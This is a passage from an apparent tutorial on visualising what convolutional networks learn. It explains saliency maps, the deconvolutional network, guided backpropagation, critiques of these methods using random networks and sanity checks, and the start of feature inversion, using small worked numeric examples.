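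In *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014) examined the question with far more images. They called the earlier evidence "heuristic visualizations" and used photographs of twenty kinds of object in which people had marked specific points, such as a cat's left eye. Using a network almost identical to AlexNet, they trained simple classifiers to name a marked point from the activations nearest to it. Average accuracy was 20% with layer 1, 56% with layer 4 and 54% with layer 5. The best result with SIFT, a hand-designed description of local edges, was 51%. The gap was wider for dogs, with 51% for layer 4 and 38% for SIFT. The middle layers of such networks therefore contain information about the parts of objects, as the traces of eyes and noses had suggested.

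## How do saliency maps and guided backpropagation differ from the deconvolutional network?

A saliency map shows how strongly a slight change to each pixel of a photograph would change a chosen output of the network. Guided backpropagation modifies this calculation to give sharper pictures. Like the deconvnet, both start at one neuron and work down to the pixels. All three methods treat convolution and max pooling in the same way, and differ mainly in which signals they let through at a ReLU.

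### Approximating a score by a weighted sum

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, wanted to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on the network's score for one category, such as "dog". (The scores are the outputs of the last layer, before the network turns them into probabilities.) If a score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the ranking would be easy, because the pixels with the largest weights, positive or negative, would matter most. A deep network's score is not a weighted sum, but near any given photograph I₀ a weighted sum approximates it:

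S(I) ≈ S(I₀) + w · (I − I₀)

Here w is the gradient of S at I₀, with one number for each pixel and colour. The last term is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the change in its pixel. The formula is a first-order Taylor expansion. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (2009) had already used gradients to explain the decisions of other kinds of classifier.

A small network shows how far the approximation holds. It has a row of five pixels and the same filter as before, which subtracts each pixel from its right-hand neighbour. There is no pooling. The score for a category is 10 plus the four activations multiplied by 5, 4, −6 and −3:

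```
pixels               0    2    1    4    2
filter responses       2   -1    3   -2
after ReLU             2    0    3    0
weights in score       5    4   -6   -3
```

The score is 10 + 10 − 18 = 2, and its gradient with respect to the pixels is (−5, 5, 6, −6, 0). Raising the third pixel increases the score because it weakens the third response, which counts against the category. If that pixel rises from 1 to 1.5, the approximation predicts a score of 5, which is correct. If it rises to 3, the approximation predicts 14, but the true score is 18 because the second response has become positive and adds to the score.

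A saliency map shows only the size of each gradient, so here it would be (5, 5, 6, 6, 0). In a colour photograph each pixel has three gradients, and Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest magnitude:

M = max(|w_red|, |w_green|, |w_blue|)

A pixel with the gradients 0.2, −0.9 and 0.4 in its three colour channels gets the value 0.9, the largest of the three when signs are ignored. Each saliency map takes a single backward pass. For their published examples, Simonyan and colleagues averaged ten maps from cropped and mirrored versions of the same photograph.

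### What a saliency map leaves out

Dropping the signs removes the information about whether brightening a pixel raises or lowers the score. In the example, the map gives the second and fourth pixels similar values, even though brightening the second raises the score and brightening the fourth lowers it.

Even when its signs are kept, a gradient describes how changing the image would affect the score, not why the image received its current score. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) explain in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* that the gradient shows what would make an image look more or less like a car to the network, but not what in the image already indicates a car.

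An input can contribute to the output even when its gradient is zero. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, describe an output that rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. When both inputs are 1, a slight change to either has no effect, so both gradients are zero, even though the output would be 0 without them. A saliency map can therefore be blank at the pixels that produced a high score, if they provided more evidence than was needed for that score. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation don't solve this problem either.

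### Using the maps to find objects

To test whether their maps show where an object is, Simonyan and colleagues entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest, in which programs had to draw a box around the object. They had trained their network only on category labels, without any boxes.

The most salient pixels often cover only the most distinctive part of an object, so a box around them would be too small. Simonyan and colleagues instead used the most salient 5% of pixels as examples of the object's colours and the least salient 30% as examples of the background's. A standard segmentation program then used these colours to separate foreground from background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of foreground.

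The method had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which did learn from location labels. It did better than the group's entry from the year before, which had an error of 50.0% despite learning from such labels. The maps therefore carry information about where objects are, although the colour segmentation accounts for part of this result.

### The same steps except at the ReLU

Simonyan and colleagues also compared their method with the deconvnet, layer by layer. Convolution and max pooling work the same way in both. Backpropagation uses the same flipped filters as the deconvnet and sends each signal to the position that the deconvnet's switch records. The methods differ only at the ReLU, where backpropagation lets the signal through if the ReLU's input was positive in the forward pass, while the deconvnet lets it through if the signal being passed back is itself positive.

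The one-dimensional deconvnet example in the earlier section gave the trace (0, −3, 3, 0, 0), while the gradient of the same pooled value is (0, −1, 1, 0, 0). The trace is three times as large because a deconvnet starts from the activation, which was 3, whereas backpropagation starts from 1. The two are otherwise identical because every signal in that example was positive and passed only through active neurons.

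The gradient also accounts for AlexNet's contrast normalisation, which the deconvnet skips. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, tried both approaches and found little difference in the pictures.

Zeiler and Fergus kept only positive signals because they were reconstructing activations. In backpropagation, the signal is a rate of change, which is negative when raising an activation would lower the output.

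Simonyan and colleagues considered the gradient the more general method because it applies to any layer, including the fully connected ones. They started their maps from the category scores at the top of the network, while Zeiler and Fergus started from feature maps in the convolutional layers.

### Three rules on one example

In 2014 Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, in *Striving for Simplicity*, combined the two rules and called the result guided backpropagation. Let x be the input to a ReLU on the way up and R the signal that arrives from above on the way down. The expression [x > 0] equals 1 if x is positive and 0 otherwise. The signal that continues downwards is:

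- gradient: R × [x > 0]
- deconvnet: R × [R > 0]
- guided backpropagation: R × [x > 0] × [R > 0]

In the five-pixel network, the ReLU inputs are 2, −1, 3 and −2, and the signals from above are the weights in the score:

```
forward inputs             2   -1    3   -2
backward signal            5    4   -6   -3

gradient                   5    0   -6    0
deconvnet                  5    4    0    0
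guided backpropagation     5    0    0    0
```

The gradient discards the 4 and the −3 because those two neurons were inactive, and a slight change to the pixels would not activate them. It keeps the −6, which comes from an active neuron that lowered the score.

The deconvnet discards the −6 and the −3, so it loses all the evidence against the category. It keeps the 4, even though that neuron was inactive and contributed nothing to this image's score. Guided backpropagation keeps only positive signals that come through active neurons, which leaves the 5.

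Applying the transposed filter to each row gives the pictures:

```
pixel                      1    2    3    4    5
gradient                  -5    5    6   -6    0
deconvnet                 -5    1    4    0    0
guided backpropagation    -5    5    0    0    0
```

The third and fourth pixels, where the step up in brightness activates the neuron with the weight of −6, have the strongest influence on the score. Guided backpropagation leaves both pixels blank. Shrikumar and colleagues note that, like the deconvnet, it tends to miss inputs that lower the output.

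### A network without switches

Springenberg and colleagues needed a new rule because they had built a network with no max pooling. To find out which parts of a convolutional network are necessary, they replaced each pooling layer with a convolutional layer that has a stride of 2. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten categories, one such network had an error of 9.08%, compared with 9.74% for the max-pooling network it was based on. A larger version trained on ImageNet had about a sixth as many weights as AlexNet, and its top prediction was wrong 41.2% of the time, close to AlexNet's 40.7%.

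The deconvnet uses the photograph only through the max-pooling switches, so without max pooling its result depends on the weights alone. In the five-pixel network, the result would be (−5, 1, 4, 0, 0) for any input. Samek and colleagues likewise say that in real networks without pooling, a deconvnet shows features that are salient on average and can't explain the response to a particular image.

Springenberg and colleagues at first saw this as an advantage, since a picture that doesn't depend on a photograph might show what the neuron has learned in general. It worked for the first three layers. The pictures showed that the striped edge filters normally found in the first layer appeared only in the third layer of this network.

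For higher layers, the deconvnet produced no sharp or recognisable structure. Springenberg and colleagues attribute this to the greater variation that neurons in these layers tolerate. A single pattern can represent what activates a lower-layer neuron, but a higher-layer neuron responds to many different-looking inputs, such as an object in various poses, and no single image represents them all. A reference photograph is therefore needed to select one of the patterns.

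The gradient depends on the photograph even without pooling, because its rule uses the record of which neurons were active. Guided backpropagation uses the same record, which Springenberg and colleagues think serves the same purpose as the switches in a deconvnet.

To compare the methods with and without switches, they replaced the trained network's strides with 2 × 2 max pooling, which made switches available. They then traced strong activations in the highest layers using all three rules. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without switches, while the deconvnet failed completely without them and produced less clear pictures even with them.

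The comparison could be unfair to the deconvnet, since the network was trained without pooling. Springenberg and colleagues therefore repeated it on CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet that was trained with max pooling, and guided backpropagation again gave cleaner pictures. They judged all the results by eye, using a handful of photographs. The deconvnet's failure without switches is hard to dispute because it follows from how the method works, but the evidence that guided backpropagation gives cleaner pictures is weaker.

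Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, explain why the deconvnet does much better with pooling. If any neuron in a pooling region is active, the maximum belongs to an active neuron, and the switch points to it. A signal that follows the switches therefore mostly reaches active neurons, where the gradient's rule would also let it through. This makes the deconvnet with pooling behave much like guided backpropagation. Nie and colleagues suggest that the remaining mismatch may cause the odd texture often seen in deconvnet pictures.

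### What makes the pictures sharp

Mahendran and Vedaldi arrived at the same combined rule as Springenberg and colleagues and named it DeSaliNet. To see which part of the method matters most, they made eight pictures of one strongly active neuron's response to a photograph of a trilobite. They went back through each ReLU using either one of the three rules above or a fourth that let every signal through. They combined each of these four rules with two ways of going back through max pooling, either following the switches or putting each value at the centre of its region.

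The edges of the trilobite appeared only when the rule removed negative signals. The gradient gave a fuzzy patch in roughly the right place, the deconvnet gave clear edges, and the combined rule gave the crispest result. Using the switches improved the pictures only slightly. With the combined rule, the trilobite was recognisable even without switches, and arguably crisper than the ordinary deconvnet's. This agrees with Springenberg and colleagues' finding that the record of active neurons can replace the switches.

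The sharper pictures did no better in a practical test. Mahendran and Vedaldi used the three methods to separate the main object from the background in 4,276 photographs, with a segmentation program much like the one Simonyan and colleagues had used. They scored each result against a hand-drawn outline, dividing the area the two shared by the total area they covered. For comparison, they also ran the program with the same blurred blob for every photograph.

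| Starting map | Overlap, AlexNet | Overlap, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 57.1% | 56.3% |
| Guided backpropagation | 55.6% | 56.3% |
| Deconvnet | 48.3% | 48.2% |
| Fixed blob | 46.3% | 46.3% |

The fuzzy gradient maps did at least as well as the sharp guided ones, and the deconvnet barely beat a blob made without using the photograph. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspect that the segmentation program works better with a diffuse map than with one that concentrates on outlines, so the test may understate what guided backpropagation shows. The test also measures only whether a picture marks the main object. The next section discusses whether the picture would change if someone chose a different neuron.

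### Only the gradient is a derivative

Mahendran and Vedaldi point out that, of the three methods, only the plain gradient has an exact meaning, as a derivative. Anyone can check its values by changing a pixel slightly and running the network again. In the five-pixel network, raising the third pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.6, as the gradient of 6 predicts. The deconvnet's value of 4 would wrongly predict a rise of 0.4, and guided backpropagation's value of 0 would wrongly predict no change. Springenberg and colleagues describe the results of these two rules as an "imputed version" of the gradient.

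It is therefore easy to read too much into a guided picture. Brightening the third pixel raises the score more than brightening any other, but guided backpropagation gives it a value of 0 because the influence runs through a neuron with a negative weight. *Explainable Deep Learning-based Classification of Wolff-Parkinson-White Electrocardiographic Signals* (2025), which applies the method to heart recordings, is thus only roughly right to describe it as focusing on features that positively influence the activation.

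The two modified rules can also give different pictures for networks that compute the same function. Suppose one network outputs ReLU(x) and another outputs 2 × ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), where the two terms are separate neurons. The outputs are equal for every x. At x = 3, the gradient is 1 in both networks, but the deconvnet and guided backpropagation give 1 for the first network and 2 for the second because they drop the negative term. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call the gradient's agreement across equivalent networks implementation invariance, and list both modified rules as lacking it.

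Guided backpropagation also requires choosing which ReLUs to modify, a choice the gradient doesn't involve. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested one version that changed the rule at every ReLU and another that changed it only in the convolutional layers. The gradient exists for any differentiable network, but the rules used by guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network only make sense for networks that contain ReLUs, according to the *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* of Captum, a software library for interpreting PyTorch models. Captum still offers all three methods, and its *Algorithm Descriptions* include versions for single hidden neurons.

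## Do these backward pictures describe the neuron or the image?

A backward picture depends on the neuron where the backward pass starts and on the information the network stored while processing the photograph. In 2016 Mahendran and Vedaldi changed the neuron but kept the stored information fixed, and for neurons in deep layers the picture hardly changed. Later researchers explained why, and showed that guided backpropagation can produce a clear picture even from a network with random weights. Critics have found flaws in some later tests, but not in Mahendran and Vedaldi's.

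### Changing the neuron and keeping the photograph

Mahendran and Vedaldi write a reversed network as a function of two inputs:

picture = φ†(e, r)

Here e is a list of zeros with a single 1 that selects the neuron. The stored information r consists of the pooling switches and, except in the deconvnet, the ReLU masks, which record which neurons were active.

In the usual procedure, the neuron influences the picture twice. Researchers first search a collection for the photograph that excites the neuron most, and that photograph then determines r. Even if e had no effect, the picture would show something related to the neuron, but only because of the search, not the backward pass.

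To isolate the effect of e, Mahendran and Vedaldi passed a photograph of a house through AlexNet and stored r. They then ran the backward pass from the most active neuron, another random neuron, and a random positive mixture of all the neurons. They did this at the last pooling layer and at the layer of category scores, using the deconvnet, guided backpropagation and the gradient. For each method, the three pictures looked much alike, especially at the deeper layer.

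The five-pixel network from the previous section shows how r limits the picture. With the input (0, 2, 1, 4, 2), only the first and third neurons were active, so guided backpropagation passes on positive signals at those two and nothing elsewhere. Here are the pictures for the original category and two invented ones:

```
weights in score         guided picture

 5   4  -6  -3           -5   5   0   0   0
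 2  -3   4   1           -2   2  -4   4   0
 3   6   1  -2           -3   3  -1   1   0
```

Every picture consists of upward steps in the two places where the input has them. The category determines whether each step appears and how strong it looks, but it can't add a step elsewhere or turn one upside down.

At the layer of category scores, the gradient and guided backpropagation picked out the main object in a photograph whichever category Mahendran and Vedaldi started from. The network detects the object in the forward pass and stores information that the backward pass then uses to highlight it. This is why such pictures can help find objects, as in the segmentation test described earlier, even though they are not specific to a neuron. The deconvnet, which lacks the ReLU masks, responded almost uniformly across the image at this layer.

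The area a picture covers can also mislead. Pictures from the last pooling layer cover only part of the photograph, which can suggest that the neuron detected something specific there. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that the pictures covered the same area when they used random filters in the backward pass, so the area is set by the neuron's receptive field and not by anything the neuron has learned.

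To measure how much the stored information reveals about a photograph, they trained separate networks to rebuild photographs from AlexNet's output together with the switches, the masks or both. The error was 36% lower with the switches alone than with the masks alone. With both, it was 46% lower than with the masks alone and 15% lower than with the switches alone. A trained network can learn to use any information it receives, whereas a backward pass uses it in one fixed way, so these results need not conflict with their comparison of eight reversed networks, in which the ReLU rules did more than the switches to make the pictures crisp.

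The switches and masks record where filters responded but not how strongly. Mahendran and Vedaldi compare this information to phase in a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (which fixes its position). Replacing all the amplitudes with random numbers but keeping the phases leaves the edges of the original image visible. Similarly, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation gave a recognisable picture when they started from random positive signals. The stored information put the edges in the right places, and the backward ReLU kept light and dark from being swapped.

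According to Mahendran and Vedaldi, activation maximisation avoids this problem because it starts from random noise and recomputes r at every step, so the structure does not come from a carefully chosen photograph.

### How random filters can recover an image

Nie and colleagues gave a mathematical explanation in 2018. They considered a network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that outputs category scores. All its weights are random draws from a normal distribution with mean zero. Such a network has learned nothing, so a picture of its learning should be noise. They proved that if the network has enough filters, guided backpropagation returns approximately the input image, whichever category it starts from.

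The proof rests on which filters are active. A filter responds positively to a patch if the two point in roughly the same direction, when both are treated as arrows. Take a patch of two pixels, (2, 1), and eight filters spaced evenly around a circle:

```
filter           response

( 1.0,  0.0)        2.0     active
( 0.7,  0.7)        2.1     active
( 0.0,  1.0)        1.0     active
(-0.7,  0.7)       -0.7
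(-1.0,  0.0)       -2.0
(-0.7, -0.7)       -2.1
( 0.0, -1.0)       -1.0
( 0.7, -0.7)        0.7     active
```

The four active filters add up to (2.4, 1.0), which points almost the same way as the patch. Each of them leans towards the patch, and their sideways parts mostly cancel. With many random filters the cancellation becomes nearly perfect. If w is a filter, y the patch, ‖y‖ its length and c the standard deviation of the weights, then

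average of w × [w · y > 0] = (c / √(2π)) × y / ‖y‖

The right-hand side is the patch scaled to a fixed length. Guided backpropagation multiplies each active filter by the signal from above, if that signal is positive. In a random network the signals are unrelated to the filters, so on average they only change the brightness. Adding up the recovered patches at their original positions gives the image. The proof also assumes that all patches have the same length, but in a real photograph they don't, so weaker patches come out relatively too strong.

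The gradient also keeps negative signals, which cancel the positive ones on average. In the example, signals of 1, −1, 1 and −1 at the active filters would give (−0.4, 1.0), which does not resemble the patch. Nie and colleagues proved that for a random network the gradient is close to pure noise. The deconvnet's picture is also close to pure noise when there is no pooling, because the deconvnet adds up active and inactive filters alike, and all eight filters in the example sum to zero. Max pooling changes this, since the switches point mostly to active neurons.

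The number of filters needed to recover the image well grows with the size of the filters. For filters of 3 × 3 pixels and three colours, Nie and colleagues estimate that roughly a thousand are enough for an error below 0.1. A fully connected neuron has a weight for every pixel, so a fully connected network would need vastly more neurons. In their experiments, a random convolutional network with 256 filters of 7 × 7 pixels produced a recognisable picture of a cat, while a random fully connected network with 4,096 hidden neurons produced noise. Even 70,000 fully connected neurons, on a smaller photograph, produced a worse picture than 64 convolutional filters.

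### From random to trained networks

Nie and colleagues then tested VGG-16, a standard classifier with 16 layers of weights. With random weights, both guided backpropagation and the deconvnet reproduced the cat in fine detail. With trained weights, the pictures contained less of the background. Trained first-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so smooth patches disappear, and later convolutional layers remove more. They call this partial image recovery.

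Nie and colleagues also explain why the chosen category makes little difference in the trained network. Each category's picture is a sum of pictures from the first fully connected layer, each multiplied by a positive factor. Two neurons in that layer had almost the same distribution of weights, so they argue that all the pictures being added are nearly alike. This does not strictly follow, because two neurons can have the same distribution of weights but arrange them quite differently.

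Their measurements support the conclusion anyway. For each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they picked two categories at random, made a picture for each and computed the distance between the two pictures. The average distance was much larger for the gradient than for guided backpropagation or the deconvnet, in both the random and the trained network.

This seems to contradict Mahendran and Vedaldi, who saw little change in the gradient's picture either. But they compared the pictures by eye, whereas the distance is computed pixel by pixel. Two noisy maps can cover the same object and still differ at almost every pixel, so both results may be right.

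In another test, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed a great deal, while the guided and deconvnet pictures stayed almost the same. The guided picture still showed a panda, so it did not help explain why the network had chosen "busby".

The pictures do depend on training. When Nie and colleagues loaded trained weights into VGG-16 from the bottom up, guided backpropagation removed more of the image with each convolutional layer they loaded. Loading the fully connected layers as well made almost no difference. They also randomised single layers of the trained network. Randomising the first layer blurred the picture, randomising a middle layer brought the background back, and randomising a late convolutional layer left the picture clean and without background.

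In a trained network, the pictures show which parts of the photograph get through the learned convolutional filters, and the network's decision depends on those parts. Nie and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that the two methods are in principle unrelated to the network's decisions. However, the pictures don't show how the network uses those parts to choose one category over another.

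### A filter need not look like what it detects

Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, criticise something that all three methods share, which is that they draw a neuron's weights as if the weights showed what the neuron detects. Their example needs no ReLU. Suppose a model receives two inputs of the form

x = y × (1, 0) + ε × (1, 1)

The model has to recover y, a number between −1 and 1, from two inputs. The signal direction is (1, 0), so y affects only the first input. The distractor direction is (1, 1), so a disturbance of random size ε affects both inputs equally. The right weights are (1, −1), which subtract the second input from the first and cancel the disturbance. For example, if y is 0.5 and ε is 2, the inputs are 2.5 and 2, and their difference is 0.5.

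The second input contains no signal. Its weight is −1 only because subtracting it removes the distractor. For this model, the gradient, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation all return (1, −1), which suggests that the model detects a contrast between the two inputs. If the distractor changed to (1, 2), the right weights would be (1, −0.5), even though the signal would be the same.

The weights correctly describe how the model extracts y. Among all inputs of equal overall strength, (1, −1) also produces the largest output, as with the first-layer filters earlier. But this input pattern isn't what normally makes the output vary in the data.

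Finding the signal therefore requires data as well as weights. Kindermans and colleagues estimate it as

a = cov(x, y) / var(y)

which measures how much each input tends to change when the output changes. In the example, if ε is independent of y, the first input rises by 1 for each unit of y and the second doesn't change on average. The estimate is (1, 0), as it should be.

They then tested every neuron in a trained VGG-16. For each neuron, they subtracted the estimated signal from its inputs and measured how well a weighted sum of the remainder could predict the neuron's output. A good estimate should leave little that predicts the output. In the first layer, the filters did reasonably well as estimates of the signal, which suggests that they resemble the signals there. In higher layers, they did little better than random directions. Directions estimated from data did far better in every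 layer.

This test covers neurons at every depth, but only the step from each neuron to its direct inputs. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation repeat that step at every layer down to the pixels, so they rely on the same faulty assumption each time.

Kindermans and colleagues instead propose PatternNet, which runs the backward pass with the estimated signals in place of the weights. They describe its pictures, which are crisp without any extra ReLUs, as close to the original image. Given the results on random networks, a close resemblance to the photograph is not good evidence that a picture is specific to a neuron.

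### Randomising the weights and the labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned the concern about random networks into general tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). If a picture explains what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed.

In their main test they replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down. One network was Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, which they randomised in 17 steps. They also randomised one layer at a time. The gradient maps changed substantially. They report that the guided backpropagation maps did not change, however much of the network they randomised. That claim is probably too strong, given the blurring that Nie and colleagues saw with a random first layer, but the two papers' results agree for the upper layers.

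Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that a picture of a 3 might be labelled 7. The network memorised these labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but only chance accuracy on new ones. Its guided pictures changed, but they still highlighted most of the digit. Someone who saw only those pictures could easily have taken them for a sensible explanation.

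They compared the pictures with the output of an edge detector, a simple, untrained program that marks abrupt changes in brightness. The results looked strikingly similar. Nie and colleagues had made a similar comparison and found one difference, that guided backpropagation also leaves out some of the background.

A network with a single 3 × 3 filter, a ReLU and a sum over all positions shows where the edges come from. Each pixel is an input to nine neurons, one for each position of the filter that covers it. The gradient at the pixel is the sum of the weights connecting it to the active neurons. In a uniform area, the same neurons are active around every pixel, so the gradient is the same everywhere. At an edge, the pattern of active neurons changes, which changes the gradient whether or not the filter has learned anything.

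### Criticism of the tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argue in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the images in these tests were too simple. A handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so even a correct explanation of a trained network would highlight the digit. If a random network's picture highlights it too, the two pictures will look alike, and we can learn little about the method from the similarity. Many ImageNet photographs likewise show one object in the centre.

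They designed tasks where a correct picture would look different from a random network's. In one, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, the images contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or circle, and one network was trained to classify the digit and another to identify the added shape. A third task paired small photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one photograph in each pair determined the label. In all three tasks, the guided pictures from trained networks differed clearly from those of random networks. With the paired photographs, the trained network's picture focused on the espresso, while a random network's covered both.

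So guided pictures can reflect what a network has learned. This is compatible with Mahendran and Vedaldi's result, because they compared neurons within one network, whereas Yona and Greenfeld compared different networks. A network that learns to ignore baboons may stop responding to them in its convolutional layers. Every picture traced through those layers would then lose the baboon, whichever neuron it started from.

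Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test measures similarity. A common measure, the structural similarity index, compares two maps A and B patch by patch. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances and C is a small constant. If both maps are random noise, their covariance is about zero and so is the factor, which counts as a large change. A method that ignored the network and drew noise would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in ReLU networks resemble noise, so the gradient may owe part of its success to this.

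That explains why the gradient did well but not why guided backpropagation did badly. Binder and colleagues argue that a faithful picture shouldn't change completely when the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no upper layer can respond to it, trained or random, so the lake should be missing from both pictures.

Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose two equally large groups of neurons feed into another neuron through random weights, and every activation in one group is at least ten times as large as any in the other. By their formula, when the stronger group's total contribution is positive, the weaker group's contribution matches or exceeds it at most about 3% of the time. So the same regions of the photograph will usually dominate before and after randomisation.

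This defence works only if the lower layers keep their trained weights, so it doesn't explain the detailed picture of a cat that Nie and colleagues obtained from a VGG-16 with entirely random weights.

Binder and colleagues also found that guided backpropagation beats the gradient in a different test. In each of 1,000 photographs, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest scores in each map. The network's output fell substantially more when the regions came from the guided maps. In *Hidden Monotonicity*, Zimmermann and Loho (2026) compared methods on photographs with outlined objects. The highest point of the guided map lay on the object 88.3% of the time, compared with 79.7% for integrated gradients, a widely used alternative, and 45.8% for random maps. They had tuned the layer for guided backpropagation, which gave it some advantage.

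These properties are useful for showing what matters in a photograph, but they don't settle whether the picture describes the chosen neuron. If guided backpropagation marks the main object whichever neuron it starts from, it will do well in any test where the network's answer depends on that object.

Binder and colleagues accept that changing a network's weights should change its explanations. They recommend randomising the weights only to check whether a method's explanations change at all, not to rank the methods that pass.

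### Pictures of the information used

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) argue in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* that a guided picture shows the information the network used from the input, not a score for each pixel's importance.

Their theory extends the image-recovery theorem to several methods that drop negative terms on the way down. It also needs a weaker assumption than normally distributed weights: no direction may be more likely than any other. To test this, they filled VGG-16 with random weights from three distributions and measured the alignment between each picture R and the image x:

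alignment = (R · x) / (‖R‖ ‖x‖)

This is 1 if the picture is an exact copy apart from brightness, and 0 if the two are unrelated. Weights from a ring-shaped distribution, which favours no direction, did about as well as normally distributed ones. Weights drawn evenly from a square, which favours the corners, did significantly worse, as the theory predicts.

For deeper networks, Zheng and colleagues argue that the effect builds up from layer to layer, because dropping negative terms makes the backward signal more like the activations of the layer it has reached. They prove that, for an idealised layer, a signal proportional to the activations gives a picture closer to the input than a random signal does. When they replaced the gradient's rule with the guided one, layer by layer from the top, alignment rose steadily in both random and trained networks. Alignment was weaker in the trained network,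 whose weights fit the idealised conditions less well.

The theory also predicts that deleting weights should do more damage than randomising them, because random weights can still recover an image. When Zheng and colleagues deleted most of the weights in the upper layers, the pictures lost much of their content. In a fully connected layer, for example, they kept connections from only 0.25% of the input neurons. Guided backpropagation thus needs enough varied connections in the upper layers, but the specific connections produced by training make little difference.

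If the pictures contain information that the network uses, it should be possible to feed them back in. Zheng and colleagues did this with a network trained on CIFAR-10's small images. For some images, the evidence behind the network's decision changed little when the network received the guided picture instead of the photograph. The network's original answers were correct more often for these images than for those where the evidence changed a lot.

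This account gives the pictures a clearer meaning but leaves little support for the claim that they describe a single neuron, because the information in them is what the whole network has let through. Sarpong and Commey argue more generally that such maps have meaning only relative to the assumptions behind them, and that researchers should state those assumptions.

### How far this applies to neurons in the middle layers

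Most of these tests start from category scores at the top of a network, whereas Zeiler and Fergus traced neurons in layers 2 to 5. The criticism clearly fails in the first layer, where each neuron's picture is its own filter, so a different neuron gives a different picture. The choice of neuron still matters a great deal in the second layer. In the earlier two-layer example, the slanted-edge and upright-edge neurons gave different traces on the same 4 × 4 patch.

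In higher layers, more paths connect each neuron to the pixels, and the image-recovery theorem averages over more filters, so the pictures should become more alike with depth. Zheng and colleagues provide some direct evidence from a trained VGG-16. In each layer, they started one backward pass from the strongest 10% of activations and another from the weakest 10% that were above zero. The results differed noticeably in the bottom layers, but the difference disappeared in the higher ones. They offered this as evidence against the explanation from strong activations, but it also shows that the starting point matters less with depth. Since they used large groups of neurons, differences between individual neurons may have averaged out.

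The argument about similar weights in the first fully connected layer does not apply to convolutional layers. Neurons there have limited receptive fields, so their pictures differ at least in position. Mahendran and Vedaldi still found very similar pictures for neurons at the same position in AlexNet's last pooling layer, though these were less similar than the pictures from the top of the network.

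Zeiler and Fergus's traces for the layer 5 grass map, however, show the grass more clearly than the objects in the foreground, which suggests that the stored information does not determine everything. If it did, the foreground objects should have been at least as clear as the grass. But this is a single case, chosen for display, and Mahendran and Vedaldi could not obtain a copy of that network to check it.

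By the last convolutional layers, then, a clear picture of a dog's face is weak evidence that the neuron detects dogs' faces. A better test is to trace several other neurons at the same position in the same photograph and compare the pictures. Whatever appears in all of them probably comes from the photograph, so only the differences can be evidence about the neuron. Readers cannot make this comparison with Zeiler and Fergus's display, because it pairs each trace only with its own patch.

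## How much of an image can be rebuilt from a whole layer?

Feature inversion rebuilds an image from the activations of a whole layer, whereas the methods in the previous sections start from a single neuron. It normally uses only those activations, without switches or masks from the layers below. Because a layer spreads its information about an image over many neurons, the rebuilt image can show colours and outlines that no single activation determines. It doesn't show what any particular neuron detects.

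### Searching for an image with a matching code

Researchers inverted small neural networks long before they had deep ones. Williams (1986), in *Inverting a connectionist network mapping by backpropagation of error*, and Linden and Kindermann (1989), in *Inversion of multilayer nets*, used backpropagation to search for an input that gives a chosen output. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, applied the idea to a copy of AlexNet. They added penalties that favour natural-looking images, which the early methods lacked. Their search minimises

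E(x) = ‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + λ₁R₁(x) + λ₂R₂(x)

where x is the candidate image, Φ(x) its code and Φ₀ the stored code of the original. The first term measures how far apart the two codes are. R₁ is the sum of the sixth powers of the pixel values, measured from their mean, which keeps the values in a normal range. R₂ is the total variation, which measures how much neighbouring pixels differ:

R₂(x) = sum over all pixels of ((x_right − x)² + (x_below − x)²)^(β/2)

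In the standard version of the penalty, β is 1, and a rise in brightness of 6 adds the same penalty whether it happens in one jump or is spread over four pixels. Mahendran and Vedaldi got isolated spikes in the rebuilt images with this version, so they set β to 2. One jump of 6 then adds a penalty of 36, while four rises of 1.5 together add 9. This removed the spikes but also softened real edges.

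The search works as follows:

1. Start from an image of random noise.
2. Run it forwards to the chosen layer and compute E.
3. Use backpropagation to find the gradient of E with respect to every pixel.
4. Shift each pixel a little in the direction that lowers E.
5. Repeat from step 2 until E stops falling.

This is the training loop described earlier, applied to the pixels instead of the weights. Mahendran and Vedaldi also used momentum, which adds nine tenths of the previous shift to each new one.

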